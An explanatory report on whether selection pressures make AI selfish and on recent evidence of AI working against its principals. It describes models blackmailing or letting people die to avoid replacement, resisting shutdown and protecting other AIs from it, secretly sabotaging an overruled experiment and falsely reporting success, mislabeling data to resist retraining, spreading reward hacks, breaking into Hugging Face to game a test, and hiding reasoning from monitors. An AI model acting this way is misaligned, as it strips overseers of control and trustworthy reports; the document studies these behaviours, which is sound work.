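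Hendrycks argues that some of the traits that help AI systems spread are traits nobody would ask for. Being useful helps a system spread, but it can also spread by only seeming useful or by being hard to remove. Suppose a company has to cut one of its two AI assistants, and removing one of them would take months because payroll and scheduling depend on it. The company will probably keep that one. Looser rules on an AI's behavior can also help it spread. An AI that never breaks the law will sometimes lose business to one that only avoids getting caught. Some developers might accept such losses, but Hendrycks expects others to refuse and their systems to spread.

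He calls these traits selfish, meaning that they help an AI system spread at people's expense, whatever its motives. An AI that does a job well and leaves a person unemployed is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his argument, also includes AI that helps people build smarter systems that they understand less well. The same system can therefore be helpful to its customer and selfish toward everyone else. Competition clearly rewards AI for pleasing customers, but it is much less clear whether it rewards AI for being good for people in general.

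### Breeding or wild selection?

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets the three conditions but deny that this will make it selfish. Dogs meet them too, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders chose which dogs had puppies and often killed aggressive ones. AI is also domesticated, in the sense that people control its reproduction by deciding which systems to develop, release and retire. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

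Competition between companies doesn't have to make their products more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce standards. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some early critics predicted that competition would erode its standards.

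These examples show that competition doesn't always erode safety, but AI may be harder to regulate. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI can go wrong in many more ways than a reactor, and that its developers understand it less well. They point out that breeders did well for centuries without understanding genetics, though some of their potatoes turned out poisonous. Breeders also get the traits they select for, which may not include safety. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for the same purpose.

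A capable AI might also work out which traits its developers were selecting for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with a reason to pretend must already be selfish, so pretending can't explain how it became selfish. But this reply covers only deliberate deception. If developers keep the models that score best on a flawed test of honesty, they will keep some that score well only because of the flaw, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. Boudry and Friederich see no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, but whether developers would notice depends on how good their tests are.

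AI might also seek power regardless of what selection favors, because power is useful for most goals. Boudry and Friederich leave this argument aside. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), in which Boudry restates their case, says the argument depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are linked.

Boudry and Friederich accept that if AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision, selection could produce the traits Hendrycks fears. They call such unsupervised copying "going feral." The two sides disagree mainly about how well people will use their control before then and how long they will keep it. Hendrycks expects companies to remove human checks once a system has gone months or years without needing correction.

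### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to ask whether helpfulness can spread among AIs even if it slows the growth of those that help. They follow lineages, families of AI copies that share a model or a training recipe. In each round of training and deployment, helpful copies give up some growth to provide a service such as public health, while self-directed copies do not. If nothing else happened, lineages of self-directed copies would take over.

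A flaw in their shared model, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown can make all the copies in a lineage fail together. People may then choose to restore the copies that helped them. Helping therefore puts a lineage at a small disadvantage in every normal round but makes it more likely to be restored after a disaster.

Suppose that helping reduces a copy's growth by a tenth, that a shared failure happens in one round out of 50, and that people then restore every helpful copy and no others. The table shows how large five lineages would be after 49 normal rounds and one failure, as percentages of the size a lineage would reach if it never helped anyone and never failed.

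| Copies that help | Size before the failure | Copies that people restore | Size after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | None | 0 |
| 5% | 78 | 5% | 3.9 |
| 20% | 37 | 20% | 7.4 |
| 50% | 8.1 | 50% | 4.0 |
| All | 0.6 | All | 0.6 |

The lineage that never helps is the largest until the failure destroys it. The lineage that always helps loses nothing in the failure but is tiny by then. The lineage in which a fifth of the copies help ends up largest.

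In practice, people would make mistakes about which copies had helped, and AI might be able to repair itself. If people offer restoration but no rewards in normal rounds, the share of helpful behavior that selection favors is:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each round, and c is the fraction of its growth that a copy gives up by helping. Targeting accuracy, s, is the chance that people restore a helpful copy. They restore a self-directed copy with a chance of 1 − s, so an accuracy of 0.5 is no better than chance. Self-repair, a, is the lineage's own capacity to restore copies, as a fraction of people's capacity. The favored share is 0 if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives more than 1.

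Lo and Zhao call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is the value of helping as insurance. Leakage reduces that value because people restore some copies that didn't help, and substitution reduces it because the lineage can repair itself. With a failure chance of 0.02 and a cost of 0.1, as in the example above, the formula gives these results:

| Targeting accuracy | Self-repair | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Favored helpful share |
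|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | None | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 5% of human capacity | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Small changes in accuracy or self-repair make a large difference. If accuracy is below about 0.86, selection doesn't favor any helpfulness, even among systems that can't repair themselves. Even if accuracy is perfect, helpfulness disappears once self-repair reaches about 20 percent of human capacity. AI could therefore rely on people for most of its repairs and still gain nothing by helping them.

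Rewards in normal rounds would work much better than restoration alone. At an accuracy of 0.9, a reward worth 12.5 percent of a copy's normal growth would make up for what the copy gives up by helping, and selection would then favor lineages in which every copy helps. Customers already pay for useful AI, which is a good reason for optimism. But they pay for what benefits them, so someone else would have to pay for services that benefit everyone.

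### How the reward for helping can disappear

Butler's conjecture has a gap, because unhelpful systems can share the benefits when a helpful one makes people better off. Suppose one lineage makes a country so much healthier and richer that the country can build twice as many data centers. If every lineage can use those data centers, the helpful one falls behind unless people direct their support to it.

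People might not bother to check which systems help, because checking takes time and money and those who never check still benefit when AI becomes more helpful. In the example, even if checkers made no mistakes, about 71 percent of people would have to check before selection favored any helpfulness, assuming the rest restored copies at random. When few people check, someone who starts checking spends time and money and gets nothing for it. Checking can spread if enough people already do it and they receive enough of the benefit themselves.

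Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited trait that disappears because people who check have fewer descendants. That is an implausible account of how institutions change, but people are tempted to leave the work of checking to others. Governments often deal with the same problem by taxing everyone to pay for inspectors, so that shoppers, for example, don't have to test their own milk.

AI lineages could also come to need human help less. If a lineage can protect itself better by putting resources into self-repair than by helping people, selection in the model favors self-repair and no helpfulness at all. Or the AI population could outgrow people's capacity to restore it. With an accuracy of 0.9 and self-repair at 5 percent of human capacity, population growth of only about a quarter would reduce the favored helpful share to zero. This limit applies to repairs that people have to make copy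 by copy, but not to software patches, which can fix a million copies as easily as one.

### When some helpfulness isn't enough

Selection can favor some helpful AI copies but too few for people to survive, because the share it favors depends on what makes AI grow. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful copies benefit the human population and self-directed copies harm it. If AI is so widespread that its effects outweigh everything else affecting the population, and each helpful copy does as much good as each self-directed copy does harm, at least half the copies must be helpful to keep the population from shrinking. If only 20% are helpful, each must do four times as much good as a self-directed copy does harm, and if only 8% are, about twelve times as much.

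If the share stays below the break-even point and AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population in the model eventually shrinks to nothing, even if some AI behavior remains helpful. This conclusion depends heavily on assuming that self-directed AI does harm. An AI that ran on desert sunlight and took nothing people needed could be entirely self-directed without making anyone worse off.

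The timing of failures can also decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that started from the same point and differed only in when shared failures happened. In 52 percent of them, people secured lasting growth within ten human generations. Of the two runs they describe in detail, people did well in the run with five failures in the first generation and died out in the run with only one. The extra failures held AI back while the human population grew and became better able to support it, which made helping people more worthwhile.

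### Penalties and how they fail

People can also restrict the copying of systems that don't help, without waiting for a failure. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, faking helpfulness well enough to pass every evaluation reduces it by 15 percent, and escaping human control reduces it by 20 percent. Evaluators misjudge one in ten of the systems that neither fake helpfulness nor escape. Any system they judge to be self-directed loses part of its growth as a penalty.

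| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Fakes helpfulness | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **91** | 89 | 85 | 80 |
| 30% | 73 | **87** | 85 | 80 |
| 90% | 19 | 82 | **85** | 80 |

The numbers show growth as a percentage of what a system would achieve with no costs or penalties, and bold marks the fastest-growing type. A small penalty isn't enough to make helping worthwhile. Evaluators also penalize some helpful systems by mistake, so a very large penalty slows the helpful systems enough for the fakes to overtake them. In this example, helpful systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent.

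Better evaluation would help more than harsher penalties. If evaluators misjudged one system in 20 instead of one in ten, helpful systems would grow fastest under any penalty above about 11 percent. But if faking helpfulness took less effort than helping, no penalty would work. Developers who want to breed safe AI therefore have to make faking hard. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which strong training pressure led models to hide misbehavior rather than stop it.

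Mohseni compares the penalty with what an aligned AI gives up. He assumes that AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. In one example, aligned variants leave people 20 percent of their resources and misaligned ones leave them nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 60 percent of the resources of those they catch, misaligned variants keep 70 percent on average. Aligned variants keep 80 percent, so they spread. If monitors catch only 30 percent, the average loss falls to 18 percent, and the misaligned variants take over. In general, misaligned variants can invade if their expected loss is smaller than the share that aligned variants leave to people.

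Using AI systems to monitor one another creates a tipping point, because misaligned monitors may not report misaligned systems. In the same example, suppose monitors would catch half of the misaligned variants if every monitor were aligned. Once a third of the systems are misaligned, the monitors catch only a third of the misaligned variants, whose expected loss is then 20 percent, the same as what aligned variants give up. Below that share of misaligned systems, the misaligned variants die out, and above it they take over. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

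His penalties include customers leaving and developers retiring a model, so the same test applies to domesticated AI. Under his assumptions, Boudry and Friederich's optimism is justified if these losses are likely and large enough to outweigh what a system gains by serving people less; otherwise, Hendrycks's fears are justified.

One caring AI would not be enough to protect people. Mohseni finds that when several AI systems care about people, each has a reason to give less because it benefits from what the others give. If any system with resources isn't aligned enough, people's share falls until they are no better off than they were before AI, and possibly worse off.

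### What researchers have measured

The basic conditions for selection are easy to observe, since AI models differ, new ones build on old ones, and some spread much more than others. Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so some failures will probably affect them all. Airlines and nuclear plants have well-documented safety records, but these are only indirect evidence about AI.

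The quantities that determine whether helpful AI wins are much less certain. Lo and Zhao say that the risk of shared failures, the accuracy of targeting, the capacity for self-repair and AI's effects on the human population are hard to estimate. They present their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, so a favored share of 0.20 or 0.08 is only an illustration. Mohseni also assumes, without showing it, that variants spread faster when they keep more resources. Today companies choose which models to copy, and a model that kept more for itself might earn them less.

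Selection may also be too slow for its eventual result to matter. In three sets of Lo and Zhao's simulations that began with people actively favoring helpful AI, the typical time to get close to the final helpful share ranged from 600 to 2,200 rounds of training and deployment. At 50 rounds per human generation, that is 12 to 45 generations, or at least 300 years, and technology and law would change many times before then. The behavior developers choose at the start could therefore last a long time if people keep rewarding it. If they stopped, helpfulness could disappear much faster. If helping reduced growth by 5 percent, a fully helpful lineage that began as large as a self-directed one would be only about 8 percent of its size after a single human generation.

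Somyajit Chakraborty's population model in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* is more optimistic, but it also relies on simulations rather than measurements. In the model, people and AI influence each other physically, psychologically and socially. Well-governed populations reach a stable balance in which neither dominates. Too little governance can lead to domination or a lasting relationship with few benefits, while too much can hold back development.

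Lo and Zhao similarly find that penalties can be too weak or too strong. But Chakraborty's model assumes that governance is stabilizing, so it can't show that real governments would have that effect. It also focuses on the balance between people and AI rather than on competition between helpful and unhelpful AI systems. Even a stable balance could break down if unhelpful systems replaced the helpful ones.

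### Could people and AI evolve as one?

An AI would benefit directly from helping people if it could spread only when its own human partners did well. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have suggested that people and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) explains their comparison with complex cells, which arose when two microbes merged.

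Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already described how this could work. Each child would receive an AI with algorithms copied from the parents' AIs, so families would pass on their AIs' traits along with their own. This would solve the problem of shared benefits, because an AI that helped its family do well would spread with that family, and its competitors would gain nothing.

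Companies might become such units too. Rainey (2026) notes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that companies compete but don't ordinarily have offspring. If an AI held a company's routines and knowledge, someone could copy the AI into a new business, which would hire new people and work much like the original. Competition would then favor companies that were good at copying themselves. Rainey expects that these companies would tend to select, train and keep people who complied with the AI's routines and decisions.

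A successful whole can be bad for its parts. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) argues that a human and an AI that shared a fate would still need additional organization to become a single cognitive individual.

All this is speculative, and Rainey acknowledges that current AI models don't reproduce independently. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, says the outcome depends on whether societies guide AI's integration toward cooperation. If such units do appear, the first will probably be companies rather than families, because a company could copy its AI in an afternoon, while a family takes decades to raise a new generation.

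## Do present AI systems work against the people they serve?

Today's AI systems already do things that nobody asked for. Suppose an AI assistant deletes a customer's records. It may have misread an instruction, or its owner may have used it to hide the records from a court. If it deletes records only when a prompt tells it to reach its goal no matter what, the prompt may explain the deletion. The deletion would be good evidence of rivalry if it served an end that neither users nor developers wanted, if similar things happened in many settings, and if neither confusion nor the wording of the test could explain them.

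### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether 16 AI models from several developers would harm people to protect themselves or their goals. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known scenario. A model working inside a fictional company read emails revealing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. It could accept its replacement or threaten to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a more extreme version, which *I must delete the evidence* (2026) also describes, an executive was stuck in a room that was running out of oxygen, and most of the models let the executive die.

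These rates don't reliably predict what an office assistant would do. Anthropic deliberately limited the models to a choice between failure and harm, and it called the scenario with the executive "extremely contrived." A real assistant could usually ask someone to review the decision. Still, models from competing companies all did serious harm to achieve something their fictional employer didn't want.

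The models may also have been imitating fiction. They learn from text that includes stories in which threatened machines fight back, and an affair discovered just before a shutdown sounds like one of those stories. Anthropic now largely agrees, and heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company as blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving. This explanation doesn't make the blackmail less harmful, but it suggests that better examples could change the behavior.

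Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes several attempts to reduce misaligned behavior through training. Training a model on examples of good behavior in scenarios similar to the test reduced its rate of misaligned behavior only from 22 to 15 percent. Adding reasoning about values and ethics to the examples reduced the rate to 3 percent. Training on conversations in which an AI gave good advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma worked just as well, with about 1/28 of the data. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. Anthropic says no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test.

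A perfect score on a famous test doesn't rule out other problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never misbehaved on one after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage, newer models from several companies generally refused to do harm. The paper concluded that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

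### Will models accept being switched off?

Shutdown tests rely less on invented scenarios. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behavior, reported that several leading models sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. According to BlueDot Impact, Google DeepMind researchers thought ambiguous instructions explained this better than self-preservation did. If a model is told to finish its work and also to allow a shutdown, it may be unclear which instruction takes priority.

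Palisade then made the instructions clearer. In one prompt, quoted in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, it told models that they must allow a shutdown even with the task unfinished, and that this took priority over any other instruction. Clearer wording reduced resistance but often didn't eliminate it. Most models complied, but TRT World reported that Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 still resisted. Ambiguous instructions are therefore a good explanation for some of the resistance but not all of it.

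Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that much of the earlier scheming came from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Kahn (2026) writes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the risk of scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing without such language. Businesses almost never use that language in their prompts.

Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave seven models routine work, such as grading another AI, that would lead to the other AI's shutdown if done properly. All seven sometimes protected the other AI. In 99.7 percent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an AI it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do the work and argued that the other AI deserved an appeal. The presence of another AI also affected how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism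 in 31 percent of trials with another AI present and 1 percent without one.

This is a serious problem for companies that use AI systems to supervise one another, but it doesn't show that models side with AI against people. The researchers hadn't yet tested whether models would also falsify a review to save a human employee's job. If they would, a general reluctance to cause harm might explain the results better than loyalty to other AIs.

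### Secret sabotage and open refusal

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in 14 newer models. In one scenario, an AI agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to say it withdraws consent, and the team overrules the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In one run, it reported success and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked directly.

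Of the other 11 models tested in this scenario, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once. All 11 sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission but told the team. Each model had only 20 runs, however, so a model that secretly sabotaged one experiment in ten would still have a 12 percent chance of never doing so in the test.

Confusion doesn't explain Gemini's behavior well, because the model reasoned about how to avoid attention. Suspicion that the scenario was a test is harder to rule out as an explanation. Gemini mentioned this possibility in 12 of 20 runs and secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12, compared with 4 of the other 8. The researchers had refined the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini, so its sabotage rate is a poor basis for comparing it with the other models.

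A simpler experiment provides better evidence that a model can act on a goal of its own. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude had refused to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The correct label was "non-compliant." When told that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 percent of the time. When told instead that developers would discourage whatever received the "compliant" label, it mislabeled only 17 percent of the same transcripts. For Claude Opus 4.8, the error rate fell from 74 to 3 percent.

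Only the stated consequence had changed, so it must have caused most of those errors. Unclear wording also contributed. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 7 percent, mainly because it usually declined to label. When researchers kept the original definition but added an explicit option to decline, the Claude models still gave the wrong label in 4 to 27 percent of cases. Models from other companies made far fewer errors in the original experiment, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to care about.

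Claude is contesting control with the people training the model rather than with humanity, since many people would share its objection to mass surveillance. The trainers would be relying on false labels without knowing it, a problem Claude could have avoided by refusing openly.

Obedience can also hurt people. In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asks an AI agent to help hide a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In one run, GPT-5.5 warned the investors even though the founder had told it to stop acting. Training a model simply to obey would make it less likely to take such decisions away from users, but could also make it more likely to help them deceive investors.

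### A preference for text written by AI

AI can also put people at a disadvantage without sabotaging anything. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave language models pairs of descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by AI. The models chose which item to recommend. A small group of people made similar choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often the models and the people chose the version written by GPT-4.

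| Item described | Chosen by language models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Research papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The human figures matter because AI might write better descriptions. But they came from only 13 research assistants, and the difference disappeared for film summaries written by the older GPT-3.5. The models making the choices were also old by 2026 standards. A hiring study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) also found that models preferred résumés they had written to those written by people, even when the quality was the same. They preferred their own résumés to other models' résumés too, which looks more like a bias toward a familiar style than toward AI in general.

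This bias could shift income away from people even if no AI has that goal. If AI assistants did most of the shopping, a potter who wrote her own product descriptions might lose sales to a competitor who paid for AI-written ones. She could pay for them too, but she would then be paying to avoid discrimination. This would be closer to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe than to an AI takeover.

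### How cheating spreads among agents

When AI agents share their work, one agent's misbehavior can become an example for the rest. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, recording the predictions and methods in advance. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The agents had instructions not to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Writing code just to pass the faulty test was reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

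When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. When they saw that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

Warnings worked much better if they came early. After an honest teammate's warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the earlier cheat had passed, compared with 82 percent if it showed that the cheat had passed. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 30 percent were cheating after three rounds without warnings, compared with 12 percent when honest agents posted them.

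Much of this behavior seems to come from agents treating acceptance as permission to cheat. When agents had no teammate's work to copy but were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this. A teammate's cheat also showed agents how to cheat, which may be why many copied cheats that had been rejected.

The habit also weakened when a new agent took over. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent of agents cheated on a different problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no teammate's work. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39 percent and 32 percent. If the model had a lasting goal of cheating, the fresh agent should have had it too.

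Cheating isn't inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results may not carry over to other settings. The results are still a good reason for developers to test agents in groups, because a model that behaves well alone may cheat when others do.

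### An attack on a real company

Some incidents have happened outside invented scenarios. Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which a volunteer rejected an AI agent's code for a widely used software library. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to pressure him into changing his mind.

A much larger incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents meant to work separately began exchanging messages, gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

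The agents were trying to pass a test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. The agents hoped to learn how the test was scored so they could fool it, and they were inclined to help one another. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and a few refused to take part. Much of the effort was pointless because it went toward satisfying a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

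Confusion explains more of what happened when Claude models attacked real systems in some of Anthropic's tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic says the models never left the assigned exercise or hid what they had done. But when researchers changed a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked.

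### Is cheating on a test a rival goal?

Reward hacking may be a flaw in training rather than a sign that AI has different goals from people. Developers reward models for passing tests, so the models learn to pass them in ways nobody intended. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of its systems became more common during one training run, and that the training then reinforced them. The company now rewards models for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely. It also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

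This explains well where the behavior came from and how to reduce it. But a goal that came from a training flaw can still conflict with what people want, as it did when the AI kept going to the coin's old location. Such a flaw can also lead to other harmful behavior. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment on the wider effects of reward hacking, in which the model hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to.

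### Goals, resources and leverage

The usual argument that AI will be humanity's rival requires AI to have goals of its own, and the evidence for this is mixed. Models sometimes pursue goals that their operators have rejected. But those goals range from passing a test to sparing another AI, and they often depend on the prompt or on what other agents do. None of these experiments found a goal that a model pursued in every setting.

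There is less evidence that AI systems compete with people for resources. During the Hugging Face attack, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials, access and information that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behavior, though the agents collected these things for a test and didn't try to support themselves.

People also still had power over the agents. OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated the main model behind the attack, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. But people can use that power only once they know something is wrong. OpenAI staff noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand how significant this was. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate the agents came on July 19, three days after Hugging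 Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running on those tests.

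## How concentration among few developers can weaken oversight

Outsiders learned of the July break-in because OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, which announced it. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, everyone else would have depended on OpenAI to notice the problem and report it. The public depends on AI companies like this whenever it has no other way to see what their systems do, and that matters more when only a few companies build the most capable systems.

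### How concentrated is AI development?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI systems of their time, and the lead passes back and forth among a few of them. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking based on many tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

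These companies keep their best models closed, selling access without sharing the weights. Other developers release open-weight models that anyone can download and study. On September 1, the top four models on the same index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so it has a reason to present open models favorably, but its figures come largely from other organizations' tests.

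The gap between open and closed models depends on the measure. Mozilla puts the best open model only three index points behind the closed leader. On a different index, from the research organization Epoch AI, the average gap is eight points, or about four months of progress. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on how long a task AI can handle, which means the best closed models can handle tasks about 74 percent longer. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures are also a rough guide to how far Chinese developers trail American ones. They might appear to have nearly caught up on index points but not on task length.

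The length of task that open models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But the gap widens again each time a company releases a better closed model, so the trends may not last that long.

Shares of computing power would measure concentration more directly, but outsiders have to estimate much of the data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the computing used for training was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic includes compute among the commercially sensitive information it can't publish.

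The comparisons between open and closed models also leave out unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. If those models were six months ahead of the public ones, for example, someone relying on open-weight models would be about ten months behind the most capable AI in existence, rather than four.

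Anthropic gave a more modest account of one unreleased model in August. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying "Model 2" was noticeably better at many internal tasks. The improvement was smaller than that between two Anthropic models earlier in the year. Both accounts could be right, since Anthropic may have trained stronger models by November, but outsiders can't tell from either how large the gap is.

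### Models that outsiders can't test

Outside researchers can test a model's behavior only if they have access to it. They may not get that access during internal deployment, when a developer uses a model in its own work that it hasn't released and may never release. Anthropic used Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic tasks and generating data. A flaw in such a model could affect later models before anyone outside the company had a chance to find it.

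Suppose a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and outside researchers then need three months to discover that it sabotages certain experiments. By then, the model has been writing the company's code and training data for nine months. If the company never releases the model, those researchers never discover the problem.

This concern became more urgent in November 2026. More than two dozen sources told Mills about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, where many employees no longer believed the most powerful models could be released safely. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" version for the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some people thought the companies should stop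 training new ones.

Outsiders mostly see what these models produce. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check the proof without using the model, but they can't learn from it whether the model would accept being switched off. Mills describes a proposal to keep the most capable models inside the companies and offer outsiders products based on them for science, mathematics and business. This would spread some of the benefits, but it might not let researchers test the underlying models.

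The sources are unnamed, and their claims about hidden reasoning are hard to check for the same reason the models are hard to study. There is also a good argument for holding back a dangerous model, since a release that let researchers study it would also let criminals use it. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. The harder problem is letting qualified outsiders test a model that the public shouldn't have.

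### Who decides what evaluators publish?

Evaluators can see much more than the public, but the developer often controls how much they can share. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data and took no payment.

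METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Second opinions from outside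 experts would have been especially useful for this reason, but those experts couldn't see the evidence.

Members of the British Parliament ran into the same problem. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report, but Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4, 2026. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, says the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make them hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason for not publishing something doesn't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

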